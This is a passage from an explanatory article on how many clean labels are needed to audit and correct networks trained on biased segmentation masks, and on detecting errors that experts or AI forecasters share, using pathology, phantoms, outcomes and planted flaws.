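| Mostly too large | 79.5 | 86.0 |
| Mostly too small | 83.6 | 87.4 |
| Too large or too small at random | 82.8 | 83.6 |

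The method's clearest advantage was on masks with a consistent bias, where it had 24 clean images. The other methods could train on the same 24 images. The claim about one image comes from a separate test, in which the researchers used one clean image instead of 24. They ran that test on the third kind of error, which they say has no average bias. It shows that the method can cope with one clean image when there is no consistent bias to correct, but not that one image is enough to correct such a bias.

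Their theorem can also require more than one image. Suppose the network's output differs from the pattern in its training masks by 1 pixel on average and by 2 pixels in the worst image. For 256 × 256 pixel images, the formula then requires 30 clean images for 95% confidence that the corrected borders are within about 3 pixels of the truth on average. The formula is conservative, so fewer might be enough in practice.

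The method assumes that all the masks share a single offset, and this assumption matters more than the exact number. It fails in the earlier experiment with photographs of faces, where only the women's outlines were too small. If the one clean image shows a man, the estimated offset is zero and the women's masks stay wrong. If it shows a woman, the method enlarges the men's masks too.

Even without subgroups, the offset may vary between images. If its standard deviation is 1 mm, one image gives the average offset to within about 2 mm, and 16 images give it to within about 0.5 mm. One image also can't show how much the offset varies, so it can't test the assumption the method relies on.

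Yao and colleagues also have a version that moves the border by different amounts in different places, based on the network's output. They tried it on rough outlines of cars in street photographs, using 100 clean images. But the network's confidence can't replace the clean images. In one example, a network trained on enlarged masks gave a background pixel a probability above 0.999 of belonging to the structure.

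### How many clean labels are enough

Li and Cai explain that the number of labels or images needed depends on how many unknown quantities affect the decision, not on the size of the student's representation. One can therefore be enough in one case and hundreds too few in another. Yao and colleagues assume only one unknown, the shared offset. A developer weighting m supervisors has to estimate at most m − 1 unknowns. The expected loss from imperfect weights is at most proportional to the number of unknowns divided by the number of clean labels.

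As in the audit, halving the difference in accuracy between a student and its supervisor means that about four times as many labels are needed to decide whether the student will be more accurate. The number of labels also depends on how many separate decisions the developer has to make. In Li and Cai's simulations, keeping the chance of any wrong decision to 10% took 175 clean labels for two unrelated decisions and 749 for 256 of them. When all the decisions depended on the same unknown, about 100 labels were enough however many decisions there were.

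Knowing exactly how the supervisors were trained can reduce the number of unknowns, and so can assuming that all masks have the same border offset. Unlabelled data can't confirm that either is correct. A developer who assumes a shared offset in order to use fewer clean labels needs some extra ones to check that assumption.

### When the experts share the error

All these calculations assume that the reference labels are right on average. Li and Cai allow clean labels to contain random noise, but the noise has to average to zero for every kind of input. If the experts have a systematic error, the audit measures only

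network's error − experts' error

If the network has fully learned the experts' error, the average difference between its masks and theirs is zero, as it can also be on a test set made from the same drafts as the training masks. Auditing 32,000 scans instead of 32 would only estimate that difference more precisely. Hiding the network's mask from the experts prevents anchoring, but it doesn't change what they believe.

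Adding experts helps only if they have different biases. Zhang and colleagues assume that annotators make errors independently, and they suggest using a small set of carefully checked masks to separate human mistakes from real ambiguity in the images. But checkers with the same training as the annotators may share their mistaken belief. Experts from another hospital could reveal that the two groups draw the border differently, but not which group is right.

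Finding the experts' own error requires evidence that doesn't depend on how they read the scan. A pathologist can provide some by measuring a removed organ or tumour and examining its edges under a microscope. However, tissue can shrink during preparation, which biases the measurements. If a specimen shrinks by 5% in every direction, its volume falls by 14%, almost three times the error that the audit was designed to detect. Pathology is also available only for patients who had surgery or a biopsy, and their tumours may differ from other patients'.

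A phantom, a manufactured object of known size, can be used to detect shrinkage that people and networks share. If both outline a 20 mm sphere too small on a scan, comparing their outlines with the manufacturer's measurements will show the error. But real tumours often have no sharp edge, so an accurate outline of a plastic sphere doesn't guarantee an accurate outline of a tumour.

Later outcomes can reveal missed disease. If a network and an expert both ignore a small spot that grows steadily over the next year, they probably missed a tumour. Outcomes are less useful for finding tumour outlines that are too large. If doctors treat too much tissue and the tumour never returns, the result doesn't show that a smaller outline would have been enough.

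### Tasks that people cannot judge

Outcomes can also serve as the reference for some tasks on which no expert is reliable, such as forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini with the outcomes of 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas the correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. If the three models' errors vary equally, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%, rather than the 67% expected with independent errors.

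Correlated errors aren't necessarily mistakes, however. If two perfect forecasters give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, they have identical errors. To find a systematic error, an auditor needs to check whether events happen less or more often than the models predict. Single outcomes vary so much that the auditor needs many questions. For events with a probability near 50%, detecting an average error of 5 percentage points takes about 784 independent questions, compared with 32 scans in the volume audit.

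A proof-checking program can verify each step of a formal mathematical proof, even one too long for people to follow. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what was intended. Software tests can show that a program fails on a particular input, but passing them doesn't show that the program is safe on inputs nobody tried.

Developers can also plant known flaws in programs and measure how many a model or reviewer finds. As with phantoms, the correct answer is known from how the test was made. The weakness is also similar, because people can plant only the kinds of flaw they already know about. If every reviewer overlooks some other kind of security flaw, the first independent evidence of it may be a successful attack.
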